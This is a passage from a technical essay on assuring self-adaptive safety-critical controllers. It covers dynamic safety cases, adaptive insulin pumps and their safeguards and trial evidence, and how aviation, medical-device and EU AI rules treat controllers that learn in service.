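If a system changes its own limits or settings, a safety case written before deployment may no longer match it. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, including Tim Kelly, who also co-wrote the engine proposal, address this in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) with a method called ENTRUST. Engineers write most of the safety case in advance and leave gaps for evidence available only during operation. After each change of configuration, the software fills the gaps with its latest verification results and stores the new version, so that auditors can see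 why it made the change.

Their example is an underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, using no more than 120 joules. When a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new speed and combination of sensors that meet both requirements. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle stops. Stopping is a clear answer to a search that takes too long, but a jet engine in flight has no equivalent option.

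*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* by Diemert and Weber (2022) clarifies how much such a safety case has to prove. If engineers approve every setting in advance, the case only has to show that the system chooses among them correctly. If the system creates settings that nobody has seen, as in the engine proposal, the case must also show that the automatic check is good enough, that the system will not apply a setting that fails it, and that the system responds when later measurements cast doubt on the check's result.

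Diemert and Weber give the example of a water heater that redesigns its own neural network. Each new network must pass a set of simulations before it takes control. If the water then spends more than a minute in an hour within 5 per cent of the 90 °C danger limit, the heater returns to a safe configuration. The heater's danger limit is fixed, but in the engine proposal the surge margin can also change, so the safety case would also have to justify the new limit.

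Approving the variants beforehand is more restrictive but much easier to defend. Schneider and colleagues describe conditional safety certificates for farm machinery, where a baler may control the speed and steering of a tractor made by another company. Experts certify in advance what the baler can guarantee for each level of assurance the tractor might offer. When a farmer connects the two, the machines exchange this information and can set a suitable maximum speed. An engine could use the same approach with a few certified sets of limits, but this would not help in an emergency that none of those sets covered.

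More recent work measures how strongly operating experience supports a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and colleagues give the example of a neural network that detects traffic cones. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6 per cent. Ten more misses in a row would lower this only to 95.2 per cent, although they might mean the detector had stopped working. Herd and colleagues therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually while the detector performs well and cuts it immediately after a violation. They demonstrated the rule in simulated driving.

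The method assumes that successive periods of observation are independent, but one bank of fog could affect several in a row. A fall in confidence also doesn't determine what the vehicle should do next. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) comes closer to connecting confidence to action. It links the risk of each event to the barriers meant to prevent it, such as a monitor or a backup controller, and treats the remaining risk as a value that changes over the system's life.

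Keeping a whole safety case current is harder than updating one number. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes tools that identify which parts of a case are affected by a software update or a persistent alarm, so engineers don't have to redo the rest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still lists obstacles, including too much incoming evidence, the computation needed to revise arguments, and a lack of common standards.

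### The parts that exist

These projects have realised much of the loop, but in separate systems:

| Part of the 2009 loop | Furthest realisation | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating present and future risk | SINADRA software | Driving simulator |
| Weighing one risk against another | McGlynn and colleagues | Simulated aircraft and engine |
| Predicting engine behaviour on board | Models that Wei and colleagues review | Engine control and health monitoring |
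| Checking new settings before use | Calinescu and colleagues | Data centres and online services |
| Updating the safety case | ENTRUST | Prototype software for an underwater vehicle and currency trading |
| Writing a safety policy automatically | Kurd and colleagues | Worked example |
| Searching for engine settings under changed limits | Kurd and colleagues | Proposed design, with illustrations on an engine model |

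None of this work loosened a safety limit on a running engine. Turning an estimate of risk into a different vane angle or fuel flow would require writing the policy and searching for settings that satisfy it, which are the two least developed parts of the work.

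## Adaptive insulin dosing and its safeguards

Some insulin pumps in daily use already revise one of their own limits. The Omnipod 5, from the US company Insulet, recalculates how much insulin it may deliver automatically each time the wearer puts on a new pump. This resembles the loop proposed for jet engines but is more modest. It follows a fixed rule and changes over days instead of seconds, and the wearer can check the result with a finger-prick blood test.

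In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. Automated insulin delivery replaces part of that function with a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm that calculates doses, and a pump. The pump delivers a small background dose all day, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, mainly for meals. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) gives the safe range for blood glucose as 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

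### Slow insulin and two opposite hazards

Insulin injected under the skin works slowly. Vettoretti and Facchinetti cite a study in which blood insulin peaked 60 minutes after a bolus. Suppose a person's glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. Even if the pump stops at once, the insulin from the past hour keeps working, and glucose may fall below 70 half an hour later. The pump cannot remove insulin, so only food or the hormone glucagon will raise glucose quickly. In simulations reported in *A closed-loop artificial pancreas based on risk management*, even a controller optimised with hindsight kept only 92 per cent of glucose values in range.

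Meals cause the opposite difficulty, because glucose from food can reach the blood before insulin given in response takes effect. Wearers of the Omnipod 5 and the MiniMed 780G therefore still have to request a bolus when they eat. If they forget, the algorithm responds late, and a dose large enough to bring down the peak may still be working after the body has absorbed the meal. According to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*, the 780G can detect a forgotten meal and deliver correction doses. It also reduces a requested meal bolus if it predicts low glucose within the next four hours.

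Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal buildup of acids in the blood. Stopping the pump when glucose is low is therefore safe only for a limited time.

An early commercial pump stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours if its sensor detected low glucose and the wearer did not respond to the alarm. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* justifies this by noting that low readings lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures, and that the wearer may already be unconscious. The two-hour limit reduces the harm when a false low reading stops insulin for someone who needs it.

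### What adapts and what stays fixed

The Omnipod 5's pump, called a Pod, sticks to the skin for up to three days. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) describes adaptation at two speeds. Every five minutes, the algorithm adjusts the dose according to current glucose and a prediction for the next 60 minutes. At each Pod change, it sets a new baseline rate from the wearer's total daily insulin over recent weeks. For example, if someone uses 48 units a day and half of it covers background needs, the baseline would be 1 unit an hour, or about 0.08 units every five minutes.

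The first Pod has no history, so it estimates the daily insulin total from the basal programme the wearer entered for manual use, and an extra limit restricts its five-minute adjustments. The next Pod can use history if the system has collected at least 48 hours of it.

The maximum automatic dose also depends on recent daily insulin, and the wearer cannot change it directly. For every wearer, the system always pauses insulin after a reading below 60 mg/dL. The wearer can choose a target between 100 and 150 mg/dL, and a higher target leads to less insulin.

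A maximum that adapts to the wearer's needs suits both a small child and a large adult, but errors can also change it. The daily total includes all the insulin the pump delivered, even insulin given because a sensor read too high. Several days of such readings could therefore raise the next Pod's baseline and its maximum. Using weeks of history reduces the effect of these errors but slows adaptation to a real change, such as an illness.

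The 780G's automatic mode, SmartGuard, cannot start until the pump has delivered insulin for a 48-hour warm-up period. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* describes a controller that responds to the size of the glucose error, its accumulation and its rate of change, much like the learning signal on NASA's F-15. The controller also accounts for insulin still active in the body. The pump uses its recent delivery history to calculate doses and sets the maximum basal rate automatically.

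The pump's record of insulin delivery can be false if someone has practised pressing its buttons without receiving the insulin. Medtronic warns that anyone who has done this in the past 21 days must clear the record before starting SmartGuard, because the pump may otherwise deliver too much or too little insulin. MiniMed (2026) also warns against using SmartGuard for people who need less than 8 or more than 250 units a day. The prescriber has to apply these limits on the operating context before adaptation begins.

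### When readings stop or insulin has no effect

Both systems treat missing sensor data as a reason to stop adjusting doses, while keeping some insulin flowing:

| Event | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data stop | After 20 minutes, enters a "Limited" state with no glucose-based adjustment | Delivers a fixed basal rate for up to 4 hours |
| Delivery stays at its maximum | Alarm tells the wearer to check blood glucose | After 7 hours, requests a blood glucose reading |
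| Delivery stays paused or at its minimum | Alarm; newer Pods also enter the Limited state | After 3 to 6 hours, requests a blood glucose reading |
| Problem continues | Stays in the Limited state until sensor data return or the wearer chooses manual mode | Leaves SmartGuard and starts the manual basal programme |

In its Limited state, the Omnipod 5 delivers insulin at the Pod's adaptive rate or the manual programme's rate, whichever is lower. If the system had already paused insulin when glucose readings stopped, it resumes delivery at the lower rate after an hour without readings. It does this without knowing the wearer's current glucose because a longer pause would also be dangerous.

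The alarms for prolonged maximum or minimum delivery flag problems whose cause the algorithm cannot identify. If the Omnipod 5 has delivered its maximum for a long time and glucose has hardly moved, the sensor may be wrong, insulin may be leaking under the Pod, or the wearer may need more insulin. A higher dose would be dangerous if the sensor is wrong. A finger-prick blood test gives an independent measurement, like the second distance sensor that would have saved the delivery vehicle.

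This safeguard works only if someone is awake to respond. Vettoretti and Facchinetti point out that people often sleep through glucose alarms. The 780G sounds a siren if nobody clears its request for a blood test within ten minutes, but by then it may already have delivered insulin at the maximum rate for seven hours.

Medtronic's final fallback, the manual basal programme, can go out of date in the same way as the delivery vehicle's backup. If a wearer has lost weight and now needs 0.7 units an hour, a programme set last year might still deliver 1.1. The 780G partly guards against this by warning wearers when the manual programme would deliver significantly more than they typically need. The Omnipod 5's rule of choosing the lower rate protects wearers better, but only until they switch to manual mode.

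### Scaling insulin down as risk rises

If the basal rate is too high, a pump that switches fully off and on can make glucose oscillate, much like the chatter between a main controller and its backup, but slower. The University of Virginia patent *CGM-based prevention of hypoglycemia via hypoglycemia risk assessment* (Kovatchev, Breton and Patek, 2017) describes a method that reduces insulin gradually instead. Vettoretti and Facchinetti trace this method to two algorithms that Hughes and colleagues at the same university published in 2010. "Brakes" uses recent glucose readings, while "Power Brakes" uses a prediction 15 minutes ahead. The Virginia group later turned Power Brakes into a safety module for automated systems.

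The method starts from a risk scale, because equal changes in glucose are not equally dangerous. Patek, Breton and colleagues, in *Model-Based Control of Type 1 Diabetes in "Risk Space"*, give the example of a target of 110 mg/dL, where a reading 40 below it is a significant danger and one 40 above is no great concern. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* gives the risk function as

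r(G) = 10 × {1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]}²

where G is glucose in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm. The risk is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and rises in both directions. For protection against low glucose, the module counts only the risk below that point. It then multiplies the commanded insulin rate by the factor that Kovatchev and colleagues define as

φ = 1 / (1 + kR)

Here R is the risk and k sets how strongly the module reacts. For a single reading of 70 mg/dL:

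1. ln 70 = 4.248, and 4.248^1.084 = 4.797
2. 4.797 − 5.381 = −0.584
3. 1.509 × (−0.584) = −0.881
4. R = 10 × (−0.881)² = 7.8
5. With k = 1, φ = 1 / 8.8 = 0.11

A pump set to deliver 1 unit an hour would therefore deliver 0.11. The same calculation for other values shows how gradually the reduction begins:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk | Share of commanded insulin delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 112.5 | 0 | 100% |
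| 100 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 90 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 80 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 70 | 7.8 | 11% |
| 60 | 13.6 | 7% |

The pump cuts insulin earlier when the input is a predicted glucose value. If glucose is 85 and the algorithm predicts 70 in 15 minutes, the pump cuts insulin delivery to 11 per cent immediately. The later safety module predicts glucose 17 minutes ahead and also subtracts the expected effect of insulin still active in the body.

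The value of k can depend on the person, and the patent gives a formula for it based on total daily insulin and how far one unit lowers glucose. For someone who uses 40 units a day and whose glucose drops 40 mg/dL per unit, k is about 1.9, and a reading of 70 mg/dL cuts the dose to only 6 per cent of the commanded insulin.

Reducing insulin is not always enough to prevent hypoglycemia, so the patent adds a traffic light. It turns yellow when less insulin should prevent hypoglycemia, and red when hypoglycemia will occur whatever the pump does. The red light might come on at 65 mg/dL, to give the wearer time to eat something.

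Kovatchev and colleagues tested the brakes on 100 virtual patients who were receiving twice the basal insulin they needed. The brakes reduced the share whose glucose fell below 60 mg/dL from 46 to 15 per cent. The comparison isolates the effect of the brakes, but only in simulated patients and for one kind of error, and the 15 per cent whose glucose still fell that low would have needed food.

Because φ is a multiplier, it sets no absolute cap on the dose, which is a limitation when the main controller adapts. At 70 mg/dL, if the controller commanded nine times the normal rate, the pump would still deliver about the normal rate. The brakes therefore need a separate maximum dose. The controller must also receive the amount of insulin the pump actually delivered, or it may adapt incorrectly, as the factory robot's controller could when its monitor braked.

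### When one sensor misleads everything

The automatic adjustments and the safeguards depend on the same glucose sensor. If true glucose is 70 mg/dL and the sensor reads 100, the brakes let through 67 per cent of the commanded insulin instead of 11 per cent. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a downward trend would eventually lead to a severe reduction in insulin even if the sensor read too high. That is true of a constant error, but if the sensor read 30 mg/dL too high, true glucose would be 50 when it displayed 80.

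Some medicines cause such errors. Medtronic warns that hydroxyurea, a treatment for certain cancers and sickle cell anaemia, makes the sensor read high. This can cause too much insulin to be delivered, missed alarms, and delayed or failed pump suspension. Medtronic tells people who take hydroxyurea not to use the sensor. For paracetamol, which can also raise the readings, it recommends a higher temporary target and blood tests for up to eight hours.

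Insulet's manual warns that falsely high sensor readings can lead to excessive insulin, seizures and death, and that falsely low readings can stop insulin long enough to cause fatal ketoacidosis. Insulet instructs users to trust symptoms over the sensor, test their blood glucose, and switch to manual mode if the readings seem wrong, which protects an alert adult much better than a sleeping child.

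### Evidence for the monitor alone

The clearest evidence that stopping a pump helps comes from trials in which nothing else was automatic. ACP's *Automatic insulin pump interruption reduced nocturnal hypoglycemia* (2013) reports an industry-funded trial in people who had already had low glucose at night. The 121 people randomly assigned to a pump that stopped at a low glucose threshold were less likely to have low glucose at night than those assigned to a pump without this feature.

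Stopping insulin before glucose is low should prevent more episodes, but it also creates more false alarms. Vettoretti and Facchinetti describe several versions tried by Bruce Buckingham's group, including one that predicted glucose 70 minutes ahead. In a clinic, where the researchers deliberately caused low glucose by raising the basal rate, this version prevented 11 of 15 episodes, but 13 of the 15 people then went above 180 mg/dL. At home, it reduced the share of nights with low glucose from 26 to 19 per cent, while average morning glucose rose from 125 to 158 mg/dL.

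The group then shortened the prediction to 30 minutes and restarted insulin as soon as glucose began to rise. It also kept the system from stopping insulin when readings suddenly dropped by 40 mg/dL or more, since pressure on the sensor can cause a false low. Low glucose occurred on 16 per cent of nights with the revised system and 30 per cent without it, and morning glucose averaged 144 mg/dL with it and 133 without it. The revised version looks better than the earlier one on both hazards, but the group made several changes together, so the results cannot show how much the shorter prediction contributed.

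These trials tested monitors on pumps with preset basal rates. An adaptive controller may already have reduced insulin by the time a monitor would act, leaving less hypoglycaemia for the monitor to prevent. On the 780G, the suspend functions are off while SmartGuard is active and available again in manual mode, so the trial results support that fallback mode more directly than they support SmartGuard.

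### Evidence for the whole product

The manufacturers' main trials measured the combined effect of the sensor, adaptation, limits, alarms and the attention of people who knew they were in a study. Insulet's trial enrolled 240 people with type 1 diabetes, who spent two weeks on their usual treatment and then three months on the Omnipod 5. Medtronic's trial of the 780G with a newer sensor enrolled 250, of whom 212 completed it. Neither trial had a control group. HbA1c, in the table below, is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

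| Product and age group | HbA1c before | HbA1c after | Time at 70–180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5, 6 to 13 years | 7.67% | 6.99% | 68.0% |
| Omnipod 5, 14 to 70 years | 7.16% | 6.78% | 73.9% |
| 780G, 7 to 17 years | 7.7% | 7.3% | 71.4% |
| 780G, 18 to 80 years | 7.4% | 6.7% | 80.2% |

On their usual treatment, the children in the Omnipod trial had spent 52.5 per cent of the time in range and the older group 64.7 per cent. Insulet reports less time below 70 mg/dL only for the older group, so the children's gain came from fewer high readings. The table is a poor basis for comparing the products because the 780G's time in range comes from the last stage of its trial, when doctors had chosen each person's settings, and some of its participants had already used automated pumps.

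Insulet acknowledges that the lack of a control group could exaggerate the improvement. Its trial also excluded the people for whom a safeguard matters most, those with severe low glucose or ketoacidosis in the previous six months.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that the whole system works. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten such trials, which included 786 adults in total. Automated delivery increased time in range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day, compared with conventional insulin treatment.

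The 780G trial had too few serious events to test the system's safeguards. Two adults had severe low glucose and one had ketoacidosis, but the investigators did not attribute these events to the device. They classed four cases of severe high glucose during the study period as device-related, three of them in children. Medtronic lists blocked infusion tubing among the causes of high glucose, and an algorithm cannot correct a blockage by commanding more insulin.

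About 220 people used the system for three months, or about 55 person-years in total. If a safeguard failed dangerously once every 100 person-years, a trial of this size would have a better than even chance of recording no such failure. A good average time in range is also weak evidence about how often these failures occur.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Most neural networks tested in people took over the calculations of an existing algorithm. Model predictive control, a common method, simulates the effect of possible doses over the coming hours and picks the best, which takes a lot of computing for a small device. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which each participant used both a neural network and model predictive control. The network needed one-sixth of the computation and kept glucose in range 86.1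 per cent of the time, against 87.5 per cent for model predictive control. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9 per cent of the time with the network and 1.8 per cent with model predictive control.

A smaller network, AIDANET, takes up 11 kilobytes. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) reports a trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults used it for a week and their usual automated system for another. They spent 67.7 per cent of the time in range without announcing meals, and 70.5 per cent with a simplified meal bolus. Time below 70 mg/dL was about 1.6 per cent.

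The researchers also compared the network with the algorithm it replaced, which tested the controller's behaviour as well as its results. In 99 per cent of cases, the network's small automatic doses differed from the algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, and they never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. That is reassuring, but small errors can add up. If every dose for an hour were 0.032 units too large, the wearer would get almost 0.4 units extra. At 288 doses a day, the remaining 1 per cent is about three larger differences daily. Data from six people over one week are also far too limited to show how the network handles rare conditions.

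In reinforcement learning, a controller tries different doses and learns which ones earn the highest score. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) describes one such controller, which researchers tested on virtual patients who ate without announcing their meals. Trial and error is acceptable in a simulator because no real person receives the overdoses or underdoses that result from bad trials.

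Researchers constrain the learning controller from outside or during its training. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines "proactive guidance" with "reactive correction". *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control and adds a safety limiter.

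*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) builds caution into the reward used to train its model. The reward adds up to 0.2 points for glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL and subtracts 1 point for glucose below 70 or at least 220. It also subtracts 0.001a², where a is the size of the dosing action. This penalty is 0.1 points for an action of 10 and 0.9 for an action of 30, so the model learns to avoid large corrections.

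The penalty for low glucose, like the penalty for triggering a backup, is weaker than a limit because a large enough expected gain can outweigh it. The score also deducts one point whether glucose is 40 or 69 mg/dL, although 40 is far more dangerous. A fixed maximum dose in the pump would still block an excessive dose if the model had learned the wrong behaviour from its score.

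## How regulators treat controllers that learn in service

Medical regulators have approved insulin pumps that revise their own dosing limits. There is little guidance for flight controllers that learn in the same way, because aviation authorities wrote theirs for systems that stop learning before approval. US medical device law and the EU's general law on artificial intelligence give makers more freedom to change a system later, provided that they describe the changes in advance.

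Two imaginary controllers show where the regulations differ. The "tuner" has one adjustable gain, which a fixed formula moves between 0.8 and 1.25 times its approved value, and nothing else can change. The "rewriter" starts with approved control rules but replaces them with any others that seem to work better in service.

Engineers can test the tuner's whole range. It has 46 settings in steps of 0.01, so testing each one in 1,000 flight conditions takes 46,000 simulations. They must also check what happens while the gain is changing, as NASA did for its rocket. Nobody can list all the cases to test for the rewriter.

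### Aviation guidance for frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains what it expects of machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers only models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning, meaning learning in operation. It indicates what evidence EASA is likely to want from applicants, but it is not law.

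In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications, NPA 2025-07. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency's position at this stage is that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Manufacturers may still collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground and release the new version through a documented change process.

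These specifications are not yet binding, and EASA (2026) still described them as a proposal in September 2026. A second proposal has to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned that proposal for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of its concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning and more advanced automation (EASA, 2026). Guidance on reinforcement learning does not necessarily permit learning in service, because engineers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before it enters service.

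EASA also restricts how critical a machine-learning component may be. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level from A to E according to what its failure could cause, with A for catastrophic failures. Initially, EASA will accept no machine-learning components at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. A controller whose failure could crash an airliner needs level A, so this guidance rules out using a neural network for it, even one that no longer learns.

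The FAA regards learning systems as a research topic. In its 2024 roadmap, it points out that nobody can approve each version of a system that keeps changing, so the safety case has to cover the learning itself. It suggests that this may take new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for fixed models, but accepts that engineers need new methods for showing compliance.

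Repeated certification would work best for a controller that changes slowly. If a controller changed its rules after every flight and the FAA recertified it once a year, an aircraft making 1,000 flights a year would make nearly all of them under rules that no inspector had examined. Run-time monitoring would have to provide the protection between certifications.

The FAA wants to gain experience first where the risk is lower, such as on experimental aircraft and small drones. On a small drone, level D may be enough even for a system that could cause loss of control. A tuner on a small drone is therefore a more plausible early candidate than one on an airliner. The roadmap is a plan rather than a regulation, and the FAA currently settles the details of AI projects with each company.

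The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, at level C or below. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or neither. This approach does not accommodate a controller that rewrites its own rules in service, because those rules may be correct at first and wrong later.

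The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee also plans a study, due in June 2027, of what reinforcement learning would require.

These documents all concern machine learning, and it is debatable whether the tuner counts as that. Its formula never changes, and its gain is a stored number that varies in flight, like the accumulated error in an ordinary autopilot. Its maker could seek approval under the existing software rules and argue that the approved design includes the whole range of gains. But avoiding the machine-learning label would not make the tuner safe, since the X-15's controller also adjusted only its gains, within fixed limits.

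### Medical devices and changes planned in advance

In the United States, a device maker normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, provided the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. The maker can then make those changes without another submission.

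The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends a plan with three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what will change, and by how much.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the criteria that a change must meet.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, by itself and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls those risks.

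The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and those that engineers make. It also allows changes to differ between devices, for example to suit one hospital or patient. A plan can therefore cover learning in each device, but the maker must say so in advance, and each change must follow the authorised protocol.

If the tuner scales an insulin pump's correction doses, the plan could keep the gain between 0.8 and 1.25, limit changes to 0.05 a week, and return the gain to 1 if glucose is below 70 mg/dL for more than 4 per cent of a week. The maker could test both ends of the range on virtual patients and then in a trial.

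The tuner might not need a plan if the FDA reviews the formula and the range as part of the original pump, because retuning is then the approved device working as designed. That is the most natural way to understand the Omnipod 5's adaptation. A plan would be useful if the maker later wanted to widen the range or change the formula.

The rewriter fits this scheme badly. Its maker could not describe the future rules precisely enough to test them beforehand. Each pump would also have to check its new rules on its own wearer, and a week of one person's readings contains little information about rare, severe lows.

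### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 explicitly provides for systems that continue to learn. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, including safety components of products that an outside body must assess, such as many medical devices.

Article 15 requires makers of high-risk learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. The Omnipod 5 has a loop of this kind because it uses its own delivery history to set later doses.

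Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that a system makes by learning do not count as substantial if the maker determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements as it changes.

A tuner with a stated range and a fixed formula easily meets these conditions. It may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, because a formula that adjusts one gain might not do this. The rewriter is more clearly an AI system, but its maker could describe only the procedure for creating and checking new rules, which probably would not count as determining the changes in advance.

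Article 108 requires EU lawmakers to take the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when they write aviation rules, but Article 43 does not apply directly to aircraft. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. If the tuner counts as machine learning, it could therefore learn in a pump under the Act, but EASA's proposal would prevent it from doing so in an aircraft.

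Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the rules did not yet apply to a controller in a medical device in late 2026.

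Industrial robots will come under a more specific law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, from January 2027. The manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a factory robot could learn a quicker route between shelves but could not relax the rule that limits its speed while its arm is extended.

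### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating boiler. It grades these functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above. The advice covers software that analyses a hazard during operation and works out a response, much like the loop that Kurd and colleagues proposed for jet engines. Developers can depart from this advice, but they have to justify the choice to the safety assessor.

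The standard also allows designers to keep learning out of the safety function. The adaptive controller then runs the machine, while a separate protection system meets the safety requirement. In that case, designers may not assume that the controller will fail dangerously less often than once in every 100,000 hours.

Suppose the highest acceptable accident rate is one per 10 million hours. If the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the protection system can be allowed to fail in at most one of every 100 emergencies. If learning raises the controller's failure rate to once in 1,000 hours, that limit tightens to one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate the tuner's failure rate by testing it across its range, but an estimate of the rewriter's failure rate made before installation might be out of date within weeks.

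*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, is meant for use alongside IEC 61508. It explains that AI methods differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers need other arguments for safety. The guide also recommends configuration control of the data and algorithms, which means recording exactly which version of each is in use. The tuner would only have to log one number, but the rewriter would have to store every set of rules it had used.

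The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets no requirements, but it divides AI technologies into three classes. Class I covers technologies for which existing safety standards are sufficient, Class II those for which developers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps, and Class III those for which they cannot. There is a good case for putting the tuner in Class I, while the rewriter would probably be in Class III unless its maker could show that its checks were adequate.

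### The case for barring learning in service

When all the controllers in a fleet are identical, every flight hour counts as evidence about the same design. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours without a dangerous controller failure, that million hours of experience lets engineers be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three per million hours. If learning has changed each controller's rules differently, there may be only 1,000 hours of experience with each version, which supports a limit of only about three per thousand hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss of evidence, because the versions share a starting point and a method of learning, but a good record for one version would still be weak evidence about another.

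Learning in service also makes it harder to assign responsibility. The FAA holds the designer responsible for how an AI system behaves, unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere. A designer can accept responsibility for rules that engineers tested, but has less control over rules the controller learned from an airline's flights. After a crash, investigators would need to recover the exact version of the controller in use. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can track their processing and decisions.

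Retraining on the ground provides some of the benefits of learning in service without these problems. It works well when the whole fleet needs the same correction, but less well when individual machines differ. If one worn engine needs a gain of 1.1 and another needs 0.9, an update that sets both to 1 suits neither. Retraining is also too slow to help an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail.

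### The case for permitting it within assured bounds

A ban on learning in service prevents a controller from learning something false, but its fixed settings may become wrong as the machine or patient it controls changes. Brakes wear, for example, and a growing child needs more insulin.

The main technical argument for permitting learning in service is that a monitor and a backup can provide the safety guarantee, as ASTM's standard for aircraft proposes. In *AFE 87*, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) reported on a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The project concluded that the first machine-learning systems in commercial aviation would not learn in service, and that a simple monitor could maintain adequate safety if it detected and stopped bad behaviour quickly enough.

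The speed requirement is hard to meet, and the F-15's first monitor was too slow in simulation. Even a fast monitor can have the wrong limits, for instance because the aircraft is damaged. Regulators would therefore have to base permission on evidence about the particular monitor and backup, in the conditions where the controller is supposed to help.

The rules for medical devices and the AI Act offer a workable legal model, in which the maker declares the permitted changes and a regulator or independent assessor examines them once. This model suits the tuner well, and there is a good case for allowing the tuner in aircraft too, starting with small drones, if its maker can show a benefit that ground updates cannot provide. But nobody can examine the rewriter's future rules in advance, so its safety would depend entirely on the monitor and the backup. It is reasonable to bar the rewriter from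 passenger aircraft until both have been shown to work in less dangerous uses.
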